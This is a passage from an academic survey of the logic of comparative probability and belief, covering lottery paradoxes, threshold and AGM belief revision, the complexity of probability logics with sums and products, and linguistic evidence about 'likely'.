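The probability that c wins tends to 0, but the probability that a loses does not. Given that a loses, c's chance of winning is close to 0 when n is odd and close to 1 when n is even, so it has no limit. Rational monotony holds if all the relevant limits exist.

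Even so, adding rational monotony does not change which conditionals follow from a list of conditionals. The single-file orderings are total, so total orderings can refute everything that partial ones can. Rational monotony makes a difference only when the language can deny a conditional, since one of its premises is that a |~ not-b does *not* hold. Friedman and Halpern show that in this richer language, partial orderings and limiting probabilities still obey the old rules, with one extra principle for the limits, that not everything is null. Rankings and possibility measures also obey rational monotony. In general, rational monotony holds exactly when the plausibility measure meets two more conditions on pairwise disjoint events A, B and C. The first is that if B ≻ A, then C ≻ A or B ≻ C. The second is that if (B or C) ≻ A, then B ≻ A or C ≻ A.

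### An infinite lottery

Further differences appear when the language can make general statements about individuals, such as "for every ticket". In *First-Order Conditional Logic Revisited*, Friedman, Halpern and Koller consider a lottery with an infinite list of tickets. We believe that each ticket will normally lose, and also that normally some ticket will win.

Suppose every possible event has most plausible states. Each ticket loses in all the most plausible states overall, so no ticket wins in those states, which contradicts the second belief, that some ticket wins. In effect, the ordering validates AND for infinitely many conclusions at once, while System P validates it only for finitely many. Ordinal rankings have the same problem.

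Two kinds of model avoid this problem, but only with the odd assumption that each ticket is more likely to win than the one before it. The first gives ticket i possibility i/(i + 1). No ticket is the most likely, and each normally loses because others have a higher possibility. The second, an ordering without a most plausible state, can represent the lottery in the same way.

To rule out this escape, Friedman and colleagues consider a crooked lottery, in which one ticket is more likely to win than any other but will still normally lose. Suppose the possibility that this ticket wins is p. Every other ticket then has a possibility of winning of at most p. The possibility that some other ticket wins is the least upper bound of these values, so it is also at most p. It is then no more possible for the favoured ticket to lose than to win, so it does not normally lose. Plausibility orderings cannot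 represent the crooked lottery either.

Limiting probabilities can represent both lotteries. For the fair lottery, the n-th measure gives each of n tickets a chance of 1/n. Each ticket's chance tends to 0, although some ticket always wins. For the crooked lottery, the n-th measure gives ticket 1 a chance of 1/n and divides the rest equally among n² other tickets. Ticket 1's chance also tends to 0, but it is always more than n times any other ticket's.

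| Interpretation | Rational monotony | Allows the infinite lottery | Allows the crooked lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial orderings with most plausible states | no | no | no |
| Partial orderings in general | no | yes | no |
| Ordinal rankings | yes | no | no |
| Possibility measures | yes | yes | no |
| Limiting probabilities | no | yes | yes |
| Plausibility measures meeting the two conditions | no | yes | yes |

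Friedman and colleagues prove that System P and standard first-order principles together are complete for plausibility measures that meet the two conditions. The only additional principle for limiting probabilities is that not everything is null.

The problem with lotteries also arises for conditionals about proportions of a population, such as "almost all birds fly", which we can interpret by ordering individuals instead of states. For any given person, almost nobody is married to them. If AND holds for infinitely many conclusions, it follows that almost nobody is married. With limiting probabilities, the share of people married to any one person can tend to 0 while the share married to someone stays at one half.

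## Belief, probability thresholds and new information

"x is believed" can be treated as a default conditional with no condition, "normally x". Under a plausibility ordering, beliefs are closed under conjunction, so someone who believes x and believes y also believes "x and y". This closure does not hold under the threshold reading, where belief requires a probability of at least t, because the AND rule fails.

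### The lottery and the preface

According to Makinson, Henry Kyburg presented the lottery paradox at a meeting in 1959 and published it in 1961. Suppose a fair lottery has a million tickets and one prize, so ticket 1 has a 0.999999 probability of losing. If that is enough for belief, we should believe that ticket 1 will lose, and we should believe the same of every other ticket. If we may also combine these beliefs, we should believe that no ticket will win, although we know that one will. Raising the threshold doesn't remove the paradox, because it returns in a larger lottery. For any threshold t below 1, a lottery with at least 1/(1 − t) tickets is enough, so a threshold of 0.8 requires only five.

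Makinson came across the preface paradox in 1964 as a graduate student who had not heard of Kyburg's work. In the preface to a mathematics textbook, the author had admitted that errors must remain. The author believed each statement in the book but also believed that at least one was false. These beliefs cannot all be true, yet each seems reasonable, and the paradox involves no numbers.

Kyburg concluded that we must give up or restrict joining beliefs into conjunctions, and called the attachment to doing so "conjunctivitis". Makinson concluded that it can be rational to hold beliefs that cannot all be true. These conclusions are compatible, because a person with inconsistent beliefs can avoid believing any single contradiction by not joining them all.

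Anyone who wants beliefs to be closed under conjunction must reject some other step. For the lottery, a natural ordering makes the million outcomes equally plausible, so one has no belief about whether any particular ticket will lose, however likely that is. Some philosophers go further and accept only certainties. Kyburg replied in 1963 that this would leave us with almost no beliefs about the world. The preface paradox is harder to handle with an ordering, because the author has to withdraw either the apology or some statement in the book, and no particular statement looks doubtful. Makinson also considers a practical defence of conjunction, that people can't keep track of probabilities and so treat a belief as certain until something goes wrong. This describes much everyday reasoning fairly well, but Makinson objects that we can often keep track of how sure we are, at least roughly.

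Kyburg never gave up the probability threshold for acceptance. In *Probabilistic Acceptance* (1997) he grants that accepting probable statements has its oddities, but argues that some of them are less awkward than the difficulties of rival formalisms.

### The logic of "probably"

Modal logics add a one-place operator to propositional logic. Here we can write □x for "x is believed" or "probably x". The philosopher Charles Hamblin asked in 1959 whether someone who says "it's probably going to rain" is using numerical probability at all, and considered an alternative in which "x or y" is only as plausible as the more plausible of the two. In 1969 John Burgess added "probably" to S5, a standard logic of necessity, and gave a procedure for deciding which sentences of the combined system are theorems. Kyburg and Choh Man Teng later connected belief at a high threshold with a modal system called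 EMN, which has three principles:

- E: if x and y are logically equivalent, then □x and □y are too.
- M: if □(x and y), then □x and □y.
- N: □⊤.

EMN lacks principle C, that □x and □y together imply □(x and y). Adding C gives the basic logic of necessity, whose principles also hold for belief under an ordering.

If the threshold is above one half, we can add the principle D, that □x rules out □(not x). But E, M, N and D do not capture everything that follows from the probabilities. Suppose that six horses run, and someone thinks the winner will probably come from {1, 2, 3}, probably from {1, 4, 5}, probably from {2, 4, 6} and probably from {3, 5, 6}. Any two groups share a horse, so no two opinions contradict each other. If the person also accepts whatever follows from any one of these opinions, and nothing else, all four principles hold. But no probabilities fit these opinions, because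 every horse belongs to exactly two groups, so the probabilities of the groups add up to 2, while four numbers above one half add up to more than 2.

The missing principles, like finite cancellation, depend on how many times each state occurs. Wolfgang Lenzen used Scott's theorem to obtain a complete system for "more likely than not", and Jan van Eijck and Bryan Renne later reworked it. Other thresholds give different logics. At t = 0.8, any four beliefs can be true together, because their chances of being false add up to at most 0.8. This fails at t = 0.7. In a four-ticket lottery with one winner, each ticket loses with probability 0.75, but all four cannot lose.

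### Old beliefs and new information

The dominant theory of how beliefs should change, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and Makinson, who published it in 1985. It assumes that a person's beliefs are logically closed, and its guiding idea is to change them as little as the news allows. Two of its postulates do most of the work:

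- Inclusion: after learning a, believe only what follows logically from a and the old beliefs.
- Preservation: if a is consistent with the old beliefs, keep all of them.

A plausibility ordering that ranks every pair of states satisfies both preservation and rational monotony. Preservation is the case of rational monotony in which the first condition is empty, and it can fail when some pairs of states are unranked.

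*Two Approaches to Belief Revision* (Shear and Fitelson, 2018) compares AGM with threshold revision, in which one conditions one's probabilities on a and then believes whatever has a probability of at least t. Threshold revision always satisfies Inclusion, because "not a, or x" is at least as probable as x is given a. So if x reaches the threshold after one learns a, "not a, or x" had already reached it, and x follows from that belief and a.

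Preservation does not always hold. Suppose that the horse Fireball is certain to win on dry ground and wins two times out of three on wet ground:

| Ground | Fireball wins | Fireball loses |
|---|---|---|
| dry | 0.55 | 0 |
| wet | 0.30 | 0.15 |

At t = 0.8, someone with these probabilities believes that Fireball will win, because the two winning cases add up to 0.85. Their only other beliefs are those that follow from this one, since no combination that leaves out a winning case exceeds 0.7. Wet ground, at 0.45, is consistent with their beliefs, so AGM requires them to keep believing that Fireball will win if they learn that the ground is wet. But the probability of a win then falls to 0.30/0.45, or about 0.67, which is below the threshold, so they no longer believe it.

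The lottery paradox does not arise here, because the person's beliefs are consistent and logically closed both before and after the news. Shear and Fitelson stress this about their similar example with coloured shapes in an urn. The disagreement is about whether evidence against a belief can be a reason to drop it even if it doesn't refute the belief. In this example the threshold reading gives the better answer, because most of the confidence in Fireball came from the chance of dry ground, and that chance has gone.

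### What the golden threshold guarantees

In this comparison, Shear and Fitelson prove one result for thresholds up to about 0.618 and another for higher thresholds. The exact dividing value is the inverse of the golden ratio, the positive solution of t² + t = 1.

If t is at most 0.618 and a person's beliefs are consistent and closed, then threshold revision obeys Preservation. Suppose the person believes x, and a is consistent with their beliefs. If they believe a, they also believe "x and a", so the probability of x given a is at least t and they keep x. If they do not believe a, its probability is below t. They also do not believe "not both x and a", because together with x that would rule out a, so "x and a" has a probability above 1 − t. If they lose x on learning a, the probability of "x and a" must also be below t times that of a, and therefore below t². Both bounds can hold only if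 1 − t < t², which requires t to be above 0.618. For every threshold between 0.618 and 1, some probabilities make a person lose x, as Fireball's do at 0.8.

Shear and Fitelson infer that threshold revision satisfies all six basic AGM postulates in this low range. This requires the further assumption that the person's beliefs are also consistent and closed after the news. Suppose that t = 0.6, and that horse a wins with probability 0.7 and b, c and d with 0.1 each. The person believes that a will win, and then learns that a has lost. Any two of the remaining horses now have a combined probability of 2/3, which is above t, so the person believes "b or c won", "b or d won" and "c or d won". These cannot all be true. Preservation does not apply, because the news contradicted an old belief, but AGM still requires the new beliefs to be consistent.

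When the threshold t is above 0.618, learning something one already believes never leads one to believe the opposite of another belief, even if one's beliefs are not closed. If x and a both have a probability of at least t, then x has a probability of at least (2t − 1)/t given a, and this is greater than 1 − t exactly when t is above 0.618. At t = 0.6 the result fails. Suppose x and a each have probability 0.6, and "x and a" has probability 0.2. Given a, the probability of x is 1/3, so anyone who learns a switches from believing x to believing not-x.

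Agreement with AGM therefore requires a threshold low enough to allow beliefs that have a 38% chance of being false. Shear and Fitelson give a true belief a value of r and a false one a value of −w, so believing x has an expected value of at least zero when its probability is at least w/(r + w). A threshold of 0.8 suits someone who thinks a false belief is four times as bad as a true one is good, and a threshold of at most 0.618 suits someone who thinks it is at most about 1.6 times as bad. They conclude that AGM is the riskier policy. A follower of AGM could agree and still prefer it, because it allows people to reason from their beliefs without going back to the probabilities each time.

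### A threshold that depends on the probabilities

Hannes Leitgeb has tried to keep both a probability threshold and beliefs that are closed under logical consequence. In his stability theory, a set S of states is stable if its probability stays above one half after any news consistent with S. The worst news leaves only one state of S and all the states outside S, so S is stable exactly when each of its states is more probable than all the outside states together. A person may then believe whatever is true throughout S, with the probability of S as their threshold. No other sentence reaches that threshold, because a sentence that is false in some state of S has a probability of at most 1 minus that state's probability, which is less than the probability of S.

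In Fireball's race, the two winning cases form a stable set because their probabilities, 0.55 and 0.30, are each greater than the 0.15 probability of losing. The threshold is then 0.85, and the person believes that Fireball will win. After they learn that the ground is wet, winning is twice as probable as losing, so the belief is still stable. They can keep it, as AGM requires, but only by lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.67.

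It is hard to see why bad news about Fireball should relax the standard for belief. Krzysztof Mierzewski, in *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability*, doubts that anyone can justify the shift as rational without already accepting AGM. The theory also allows more than one set of beliefs for the same probabilities. The winning case on dry ground is a stable set by itself, with a threshold of 0.55, so the person may also believe that the ground is dry.

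Fixing the threshold causes a different problem. *Belief Revision from Probability* (Goodman and Salow 2023) discusses someone who will flip a coin until it lands heads. Suppose the strongest thing you believe about the number of flips is that it will be at most seven. If the first flip lands tails, you are in the same position as at the start, so you should now believe only that heads will come within seven *further* flips. You no longer believe that it will take at most seven in all, even though one tail was consistent with that belief. The same argument works for any number except one. So if the threshold is fixed and beliefs must survive any new information consistent with them, the only informative belief you can have about the number of flips is that there will be just one.

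Mierzewski (2025) works out what follows if one believes as much as stability allows, conditions on new information, and then applies the same rule again. In the race with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, no set smaller than the whole is stable, so one has no belief about the winner. After learning that c did not win, one assigns probability 4/7 to a, which is more than one half, and believes that a won. This violates Inclusion, because no earlier belief supports the conclusion. It also violates OR, because one would believe that a or c won after learning that c did not win, and also after learning that c won, but one does not believe it beforehand.

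Preservation and rational monotony hold under this rule, but Mierzewski points out that no plausibility ordering of states can represent it, and he needs a variant of Scott's cancellation conditions to axiomatize it. So beliefs can be closed under conjunction and still have a largely quantitative logic.

### Comparing the odds

Lin and Kelly (2012), in *Propositional Reasoning that Tracks Probabilistic Reasoning*, ask for a rule that tracks conditioning, meaning that revising one's beliefs directly gives the same result as conditioning one's probabilities and then forming beliefs from them. They prove that if the question has at least three possible answers, no sensible rule can track conditioning and satisfy both Inclusion and Preservation. They call a rule sensible if it never leads to a contradiction, allows belief in each answer over some range of probabilities, does not require a definite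 answer for nearly all probabilities, and never leads one to give up an answer merely because that answer has moved closer to certainty.

They give up Preservation, and support the choice with a story about two friends, Nogot and Havit, at most one of whom owns a Ford. Nogot shows us car keys and a driver's licence, so we think he probably owns one. We also think it slightly more likely that Havit owns one than that neither does. Together, these judgments are enough for us to believe that one of them owns a Ford. If we then learn that Nogot was pretending, Preservation requires us to keep that belief and conclude that Havit owns a Ford, for which we have almost no evidence.

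Their own rule compares answers in pairs. One rules out an answer if some other answer is more than k times as probable, and believes whatever is true in all the answers that remain. In Fireball's race, winning on dry ground is 3.7 times as probable as losing, so with k = 3 one rules out losing and believes that Fireball will win. If one then learns that the ground is wet, winning is only twice as probable as losing, and one gives up the belief. Learning that some answers are false never changes the odds between the others, so the rule tracks conditioning.

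The rule is equivalent to a plausibility ordering that ranks one state above another when the first is more than k times as probable as the second, and leaves all other pairs unranked. It therefore obeys System P, including AND, but not rational monotony. Of the proposals here, it keeps the most of the qualitative logic while letting the probabilities determine the beliefs.

But it allows belief in very improbable things. Goodman and Salow describe a deck that is 90% likely to be ordinary and 10% likely to be a trick deck of 52 aces of spades. If you ask which deck it is and which card you will draw, each card from the ordinary deck has a probability of about 0.017, and the trick deck has 0.1. With k = 5, you rule out all 52 ordinary possibilities and believe that you hold the trick deck, although its probability is only 0.1. With a bigger deck, you could believe something even less probable.

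Lin and Kelly could reply that you should ask only which deck it is. But the card you draw then changes the odds between the two answers without ruling either out, and the guarantees about learning hold only if this doesn't happen. A very detailed question can instead leave you believing too little. If you ask for the exact sequence of a hundred fair coin flips, every answer is equally probable, so you can't even believe that there will be fewer than 91 heads.

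Goodman and Salow's own account avoids improbable beliefs. One adds up the probabilities of the answers, starting with the most probable, until the total reaches t, and believes that the truth is among the answers counted, including any tied with the last. With t = 0.99, one believes that the coin will land heads within seven flips, and if the first flip lands tails, one believes that it will land heads by the eighth. The account also violates Inclusion. Someone who learns only that heads came within seven flips will believe that it came within six, because the probability of that is now 126/127.

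The table compares the accounts, assuming that the news only rules out answers. The two stability rows use a stability standard of one half.

| Account | Closed under conjunction | Preservation | Inclusion | How improbable a belief can be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold t | no | no | yes | t |
| Stability with a shifting threshold | yes | yes | yes | just above 1/2 |
| Strongest stable set after conditioning | yes | yes | no | just above 1/2 |
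| Lin and Kelly's odds rule | yes | no | yes | close to 0 |
| Goodman and Salow's account | yes | no | no | t |

### Recent replies

Work since 2024 has continued in both directions. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) keeps the threshold and studies cases in which a person's beliefs are deductively closed. It proposes a way to revise these beliefs with as little change as possible, applying AGM's guiding idea in a probabilistic setting.

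In *Belief revision revised*, Pearson (2025) gives a counterexample to Anticipation, a principle weaker than Preservation. According to Anticipation, if you could not justifiably believe x after learning a, nor after learning not-a, then you cannot justifiably believe x now. A fixed probability threshold for belief guarantees Anticipation, which is an instance of negation rationality. Pearson defends a theory on which you may rule out a possibility if and only if it is sufficiently improbable.

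Anticipation can fail under a simple rule of this kind, such as ruling out every state with a probability below 0.05. Suppose that wet and dry ground are equally likely, and that the states "Fireball falls on wet ground" and "Fireball falls on dry ground" each have probability 0.04. One rules out both and believes that Fireball will not fall. Learning whether the ground is wet or dry raises the probability of the remaining falling state to 0.08, so one has to give up the belief either way, even though the probability that Fireball will not fall stays at 0.92. The rule would also need an exception for large lotteries, where every ticket's chance of winning is below the cutoff and one would rule out all of them.

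## Adding sums and products to the language

So far we have changed the models and kept the sentences simple. We can also keep probability as the interpretation and use a language that can express more, for instance that one event is more than twice as likely as another. It then becomes unclear whether "qualitative" and "quantitative" describe the language or the models.

### What "qualitative" could mean

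Ibeling and colleagues note that writers often distinguish qualitative from quantitative logics but seldom define the distinction, and they discuss several candidate definitions. For Delgrande and colleagues, a logic is qualitative if its sentences contain no quantities or arithmetic operations and we can read them without thinking of quantities. Alternatively, a logic might count as qualitative if it has models without numbers, such as strings of tally marks. A stricter definition, which Ibeling and colleagues connect with Hawthorne and Makinson, treats a logic as qualitative only if it conflicts with a straightforward probabilistic reading, as System P does because of the AND rule.

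| System | No arithmetic in the sentences | Has models without numbers | Clashes with ordinary probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-case lifting and System P | yes | yes | yes |
| Comparisons of probabilities | yes | yes | no |
| Comparisons of sums of probabilities | no | yes | no |
| Comparisons of conditional probabilities | yes | unclear | no |

The definitions agree about best-case lifting but disagree about plain comparisons of probabilities. The one based on notation is also hard to apply. Delgrande and colleagues use a symbol ⊕ to join events into a list, and they compare the combined likelihoods of two lists. They call this qualitative because mathematicians also add things that are not numbers. But their language can express every linear inequality with rational coefficients, including "φ has probability at least 0.9", so banning arithmetic signs rules out very little. The strict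 definition at least reflects a difference in which inferences are valid, but it makes "rain is more likely than snow" quantitative whenever we interpret it using probabilities, even if the speaker has never thought of a number.

### Sums

Suppose we write P(φ) for the probability of φ and allow sums on either side of ≿. In a race between horses a and b, let a's probability of winning be 2/3 on one measure and 3/5 on another. Both measures rank the four events in the same order, from most to least likely: some horse wins, a wins, b wins, no horse wins. So every sentence that only compares events has the same truth value on both. But P(a) ≈ P(b) + P(b) is true on the first measure, where P(b) is 1/3, and false on the second, where P(b) + P(b) is 4/5.

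Sums can separate any two different measures, because the measures give some event different probabilities, with some fraction between them. If P(a) is 3/5 on one measure and 2/3 on the other, 5/8 lies between the two. Eight copies of P(a) then add up to less than five copies of P(⊤) on the first measure (4.8) and to more on the second (about 5.33).

The same device expresses threshold inference, including at 0.9, where plain comparisons could not express it directly. If a is not null, the probability of x given a is at least 0.9 exactly when ten copies of P(a and x) add up to at least nine copies of P(a). *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* considers a language between plain comparisons and sums, with comparisons of the form "at least k times more likely than".

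Ibeling and colleagues give a short axiom system for sums and prove it complete. It consists of propositional logic and the following axioms, in which s to z stand for any sums:

| Axiom | Content |
|---|---|
| Order | ≿ is transitive, and any two sums are comparable |
| Entailment | P(φ) ≿ P(ψ) whenever ψ entails φ |
| Non-triviality | not P(⊥) ≿ P(⊤) |
| Additivity | P(φ) ≈ P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not-ψ) |
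| Rearranging | s + t ≈ t + s, and s + (t + u) ≈ (s + t) + u |
| Zero | s + P(⊥) ≈ s |
| Double cancellation | if s + w ≿ u + z and t + z ≿ v + w, then s + t ≿ u + v |
| Removing terms | if s + t ≿ u + v and v ≿ t, then s ≿ u |

This finite list replaces the infinite one for plain comparisons because we can now write p₁ + p₁ directly. In the five-state example, we had to split states with a coin. Delgrande and colleagues had already found a finite system in 2019, with ⊕ in place of the plus sign.

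### What sums cost

Computer scientists classify a problem by how the work in the hardest cases grows with the length of the input. For a logic, the usual problem is satisfiability, which is deciding whether a given sentence is true in some model. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. It is NP-complete if it is also as hard as any problem in NP. Propositional satisfiability is the standard example, and nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly.

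Satisfiability is NP-complete for plain comparisons, and it remains so when sums are added. A sentence built from 50 simple sentences distinguishes 2⁵⁰ outcomes, over a quadrillion, and a model could spread its probability over all of them. But if m linear conditions have a solution in nonnegative numbers, they have one in which at most m of the numbers are positive. A satisfiable sentence of 300 symbols therefore has a model with at most 300 outcomes of positive probability, and these probabilities can be fractions short enough to write down. Such a model can be checked quickly, so satisfiability with sums is in NP. Plain comparisons are already NP-hard, because α ≻ ⊥ is satisfiable exactly when α is.

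IP, the logic of sets of measures, is also NP-complete. Suppose we guess which comparisons in a sentence are true. The true ones must hold on every measure, but each false one needs only one measure on which it fails, so one small measure for each false comparison is enough to confirm the guess. Finite orderings under one-to-one lifting have the same logic, so their satisfiability problem has the same complexity.

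For System P, the corresponding problem is whether a conditional b |~ y follows from n others. If it does not, some single-file ordering of states refutes it. We can keep only the first a-state for each premise a |~ x and the first b-state, because deleting the rest does not change whether any of these conditionals holds. So a line of at most n + 1 states is enough to show that b |~ y does not follow. The problem is therefore in co-NP, the class in which "no" answers have short evidence. It is also as hard as any problem in co-NP, since with no premises b |~ y follows exactly when b entails y. Validity for comparisons of probabilities, with or without sums, is co-NP-complete too. By this measure, System P is no easier than reasoning about sums of probabilities, although people often recommend qualitative systems as simpler.

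### Products

Consider two statements about a race in which Fireball runs:

- It is exactly as likely as not that it will rain and Fireball will win.
- A win for Fireball, given rain, is exactly as likely as rain.

Let r be the probability of rain. By the first statement, rain and a win together have probability 1/2, so the probability of a win given rain is 1/(2r). By the second, this equals r, so r² = 1/2 and r = 1/√2, or about 0.707, which is irrational. The two statements therefore have no model in which all probabilities are rational, although neither contains a number. Any satisfiable sentence that only compares or adds probabilities has such a model.

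The comparison "φ given ψ is at least as likely as χ given θ" implicitly involves multiplication, since it means that P(φ and ψ) × P(θ) is at least P(χ and θ) × P(ψ). If both sides have the same condition, the common factor cancels, leaving a plain comparison without multiplication. Ibeling and colleagues show that a language restricted to comparisons with the same condition on both sides is still NP-complete.

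Independence also involves a product, since φ and ψ are independent when P(φ and ψ) = P(φ) × P(ψ). Suppose we roll two fair dice and ask whether each avoids a six. Here is the distribution, next to another that Ibeling and colleagues compare it with:

| Outcome | Fair dice | Other measure |
|---|---|---|
| neither die shows a six | 25/36 | 27/36 |
| only the first shows a six | 5/36 | 4/36 |
| only the second shows a six | 5/36 | 4/36 |
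| both show a six | 1/36 | 1/36 |

Both measures rank all 16 events in the same order, but the dice are independent only under the first. Under the second, each die avoids a six with probability 31/36, so if they were independent, both would avoid it with probability (31/36)², or about 0.742. The actual probability is 0.75.

Once a language can express products, satisfiability becomes complete for ∃R, the class defined by the problem of whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in the real numbers. Another ∃R-complete problem is finding the fewest guards who can together see every part of a gallery with a given floor plan. The class contains NP, and computer scientists conjecture that it is strictly larger, but this was unproved when Ibeling and colleagues wrote in 2023. A small model no longer serves as evidence of satisfiability in the same way, because its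 probabilities may be irrational.

Ibeling and colleagues prove ∃R-completeness even for a language that can express only that two events are equally likely or that they are independent. The proof starts from systems of equations with n unknowns between 1/2 and 2, in which every equation has the form x + y = z or x × y = 1. Deciding whether such a system has a solution is as hard as any problem in ∃R. We represent each unknown x by an event of probability x/(2n). For x + y = z, we take two mutually exclusive events that are as likely as the x-event and the y-event, and require their union to be as likely as the z-event. For x × y = 1, we require the x-event and the y-event to be independent and to occur together with probability 1/(4n²). We fix this probability by dividing the certain event into 4n² equally likely parts. The resulting sentence has a model exactly when the equations have a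 solution.

Some authors had recommended independence statements as a compromise between sums and full polynomials, and this result removes the computational reason for doing so. It is also a reason not to judge difficulty by how natural a sentence sounds. "A win given rain is more likely than a fall given sunshine" may seem simpler than "a win is twice as likely as a fall", but reasoning with sentences of the first kind is harder in general, if ∃R is larger than NP. These results concern the worst cases among long sentences, so they are of little use for judging the difficulty of an inference with two or three premises.

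A finite set of axioms is enough here too, if the language has explicit signs for addition and multiplication. Ibeling and colleagues add the usual laws of multiplication to the axioms for sums, and one less familiar principle: if s ≿ t and u ≿ v, then su + tv ≿ sv + tu. This expresses (s − t)(u − v) ≥ 0 without a minus sign. For sums, the completeness proof relied on the fact that inconsistent inequalities add up to 0 > 0. For polynomials, it relies on Stengle's 1974 theorem that inconsistent inequalities always yield a contradiction if we may also multiply them together and add squares. *A Logic with Conditional Probability Operators* (Doder, Marinković and colleagues, 2010) had axiomatized a language with linear combinations of conditional probabilities. Its decision procedure uses memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the sentence, though it may take a very long time.

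Ibeling and colleagues conclude that the most robust boundary is between addition and multiplication. This boundary cuts across the definitions in the first table because it groups conditional comparisons, which contain no arithmetic signs, with polynomials, and sums with plain comparisons. The researchers leave open whether the multiplicative systems have models outside the real numbers. In one sense these systems do, since values such as 1/n and 1/n², compared as n grows, obey the same axioms. But these values are still built from numbers, unlike tally marks, so they hardly provide a non-numerical interpretation.

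A similar boundary appears in the logics of counting that van Benthem and Icard (2025) study in *Interleaving Logic and Counting*. One of their systems is close to the arithmetic of addition. Counting pairs of objects brings in multiplication, because the number of pairs with one member from A and one from B is the size of A times the size of B. The logic then becomes undecidable, meaning that no procedure can determine, for every formula, whether it is valid. Probability logics avoid this because probabilities are real numbers, and a procedure exists for deciding whether polynomial equations have real solutions but not whether they have whole-number solutions.

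### Domotor's problem

No one has yet found a complete list of axioms for a language with conditional comparisons but no arithmetic signs. Researchers credit Zoltan Domotor with solving the underlying problem for finitely many states in 1969, by finding the conditions under which a ranking of conditional events agrees with a probability measure. Ibeling and colleagues found a gap in his argument.

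Domotor turns each conditional comparison into a comparison of products and adopts two families of cancellation axioms. The first applies finite cancellation to pairs of states instead of single states. The second lets us multiply a list of comparisons and cancel events that occur equally often as factors on both sides. All these axioms are sound.

To show that they are sufficient, Domotor first uses Scott's method to assign a number to each pair of states so that the totals agree with the ranking. To get a probability measure, the number for states i and j must be the product pᵢ × pⱼ. Domotor infers this from the multiplicative axioms, with a brief appeal to a geometrical result that Ibeling and colleagues could not trace. They show with two states that the inference fails if it is supposed to cover every such assignment:

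| Pair of states | One assignment | Another assignment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1/16 | 1/12 |
| 1 and 2 | 3/16 | 3/12 |
| 2 and 1 | 3/16 | 3/12 |
| 2 and 2 | 9/16 | 5/12 |

Both assignments rank all products of events in the same order. The numbers in the first assignment are products of the probabilities 1/4 and 3/4. The numbers in the second cannot be products of this kind, because that would require 1 × 5 to equal 3 × 3.

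The example does not refute Domotor's theorem, because the ranking has an agreeing measure. The missing step is a proof that, whenever the axioms hold, at least one suitable assignment consists of products. Ibeling and colleagues prove this for two states and leave the general case open. *A Counter Example to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (2011) gives some reason not to assume that the general case holds. It uses a finite example to disprove another published result about comparative conditional probability, and the same example defeats Cox's famous justification of probability when there are finitely many states.

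Well before anyone reported the gap, Suppes and Zanotti (1982), in *Necessary and Sufficient Qualitative Axioms for Conditional Probability*, compared sums of events as well as single events. A sum assigns to each state the number of listed events that contain it. With sums included, six short axioms suffice for an agreeing measure, even with infinitely many states. The new axiom is that if A is part of B, comparing X with Y given A gives the same result as comparing their restrictions to A given B. A ranking of conditional events has an agreeing measure exactly when we can extend it to these sums without violating the axioms, and each such extension determines a unique measure.

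This theorem does not replace Domotor's, since it does not specify which comparisons between events alone can be extended. For any particular finite ranking, a computer can in principle check this by testing whether a system of quadratic inequalities has a solution. Logicians still need principles, stated for events alone, that all extendable rankings and no others satisfy.

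## What speech and reasoning experiments show

Linguists can test a theory of "at least as likely as" by comparing the inferences it makes valid with those competent speakers accept. Best-case lifting does badly on this test, although the best-known theory of English modal words uses it.

### Kratzer's account of "likely"

Angelika Kratzer treats "might", "must", "probably" and "at least as likely as" in a single framework. In the 1991 version, as Marushak describes it, the context of a conversation determines which worlds are compatible with what the speakers know and supplies a set of propositions describing the normal course of events. One world is at least as normal as another if every one of these propositions that is true in the second is also true in the first.

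Suppose the propositions are "the favourite wins" and "no horse falls". Worlds where both are true rank highest. The ordering does not rank a world where the favourite wins but a horse falls against one where an outsider wins and no horse falls. Kratzer then applies best-case lifting to this ordering to decide whether one proposition is at least as likely as another.

The account needs no numbers, and Kratzer thinks this is right. Holliday and Icard quote her as saying that knowing what the words mean does not give us the precise quantities that scientists work with.

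### Inferences that speakers accept or reject

Seth Yalcin listed twelve patterns that seem valid in English and three that seem invalid. The linguist Daniel Lassiter suggested a thirteenth valid one. The table gives examples of the most important patterns. Its last column covers one-to-one lifting, a single probability measure and a set of measures, which give the same results for every pattern in the table.

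| Inference | Speakers | Best-case lifting | The other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads is as likely as heads and as likely as tails, so heads is as likely as "heads or tails". | reject | valid | invalid |
| Heads is as likely as tails, so heads is as likely as anything. | reject | valid | invalid |
| Fireball will probably win, so a win for Fireball is as likely as anything. | reject | valid | invalid |
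| Rain is at least as likely as high winds, and high winds are likely, so rain is likely. | accept | invalid | valid |
| Denmark has some chance of winning, so "Brazil or Denmark" is more likely than "Brazil". | accept | invalid | valid |
| It will probably be wet and windy, so it will probably be wet. | accept | valid | valid |

Best-case lifting validates eleven of the thirteen accepted patterns, but also all three rejected ones. The other three interpretations match all sixteen judgments, although one-to-one lifting needs its restriction on infinite orderings to do so. Ding suggests that someone without training in logic would take "for every snow-world there is a rain-world as likely" to require a different rain-world for each snow-world, as one-to-one lifting does.

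In 2012 Kratzer proposed another lifting, under which A ≿ B unless some state in B but not in A is strictly more plausible than every state in A but not in B. The rule ignores shared states, so it satisfies quasi-additivity. But Lassiter pointed out that the union principle still holds when A shares no states with B or C, so the favourite in the three-horse race is still at least as likely to win as the other two horses together. The resulting relation is also not transitive. If horses a, b and c are evenly matched, b is at least as likely to win as a, and a is at least as likely to win as "b or c", but b is not at least as likely to win as "b or c".

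Yalcin's verdicts are his own judgements about examples, not survey results, though they are hard to dispute for coins and horses. In a small preliminary online study reported by Holliday and Icard, every participant agreed that comparing "Brazil or Qatar" with "the United States or Qatar" amounts to comparing Brazil with the United States. This supports a related principle, quasi-additivity, in simple cases.

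### Lassiter's case for probability

Lassiter compares "likely" with ordinary adjectives in *Modality, Scale Structure, and Scalar Reasoning*. If a suitcase is as heavy as each of two boxes, it may still be lighter than both together. But if a cup of tea is as hot as each of two others, it is also as hot as a mixture of the two. "Likely" behaves like "heavy", while comparisons of what one ought to do behave like "hot". For example, if phoning is at least as good as writing and at least as good as visiting, it seems to be at least as good as "writing or visiting".

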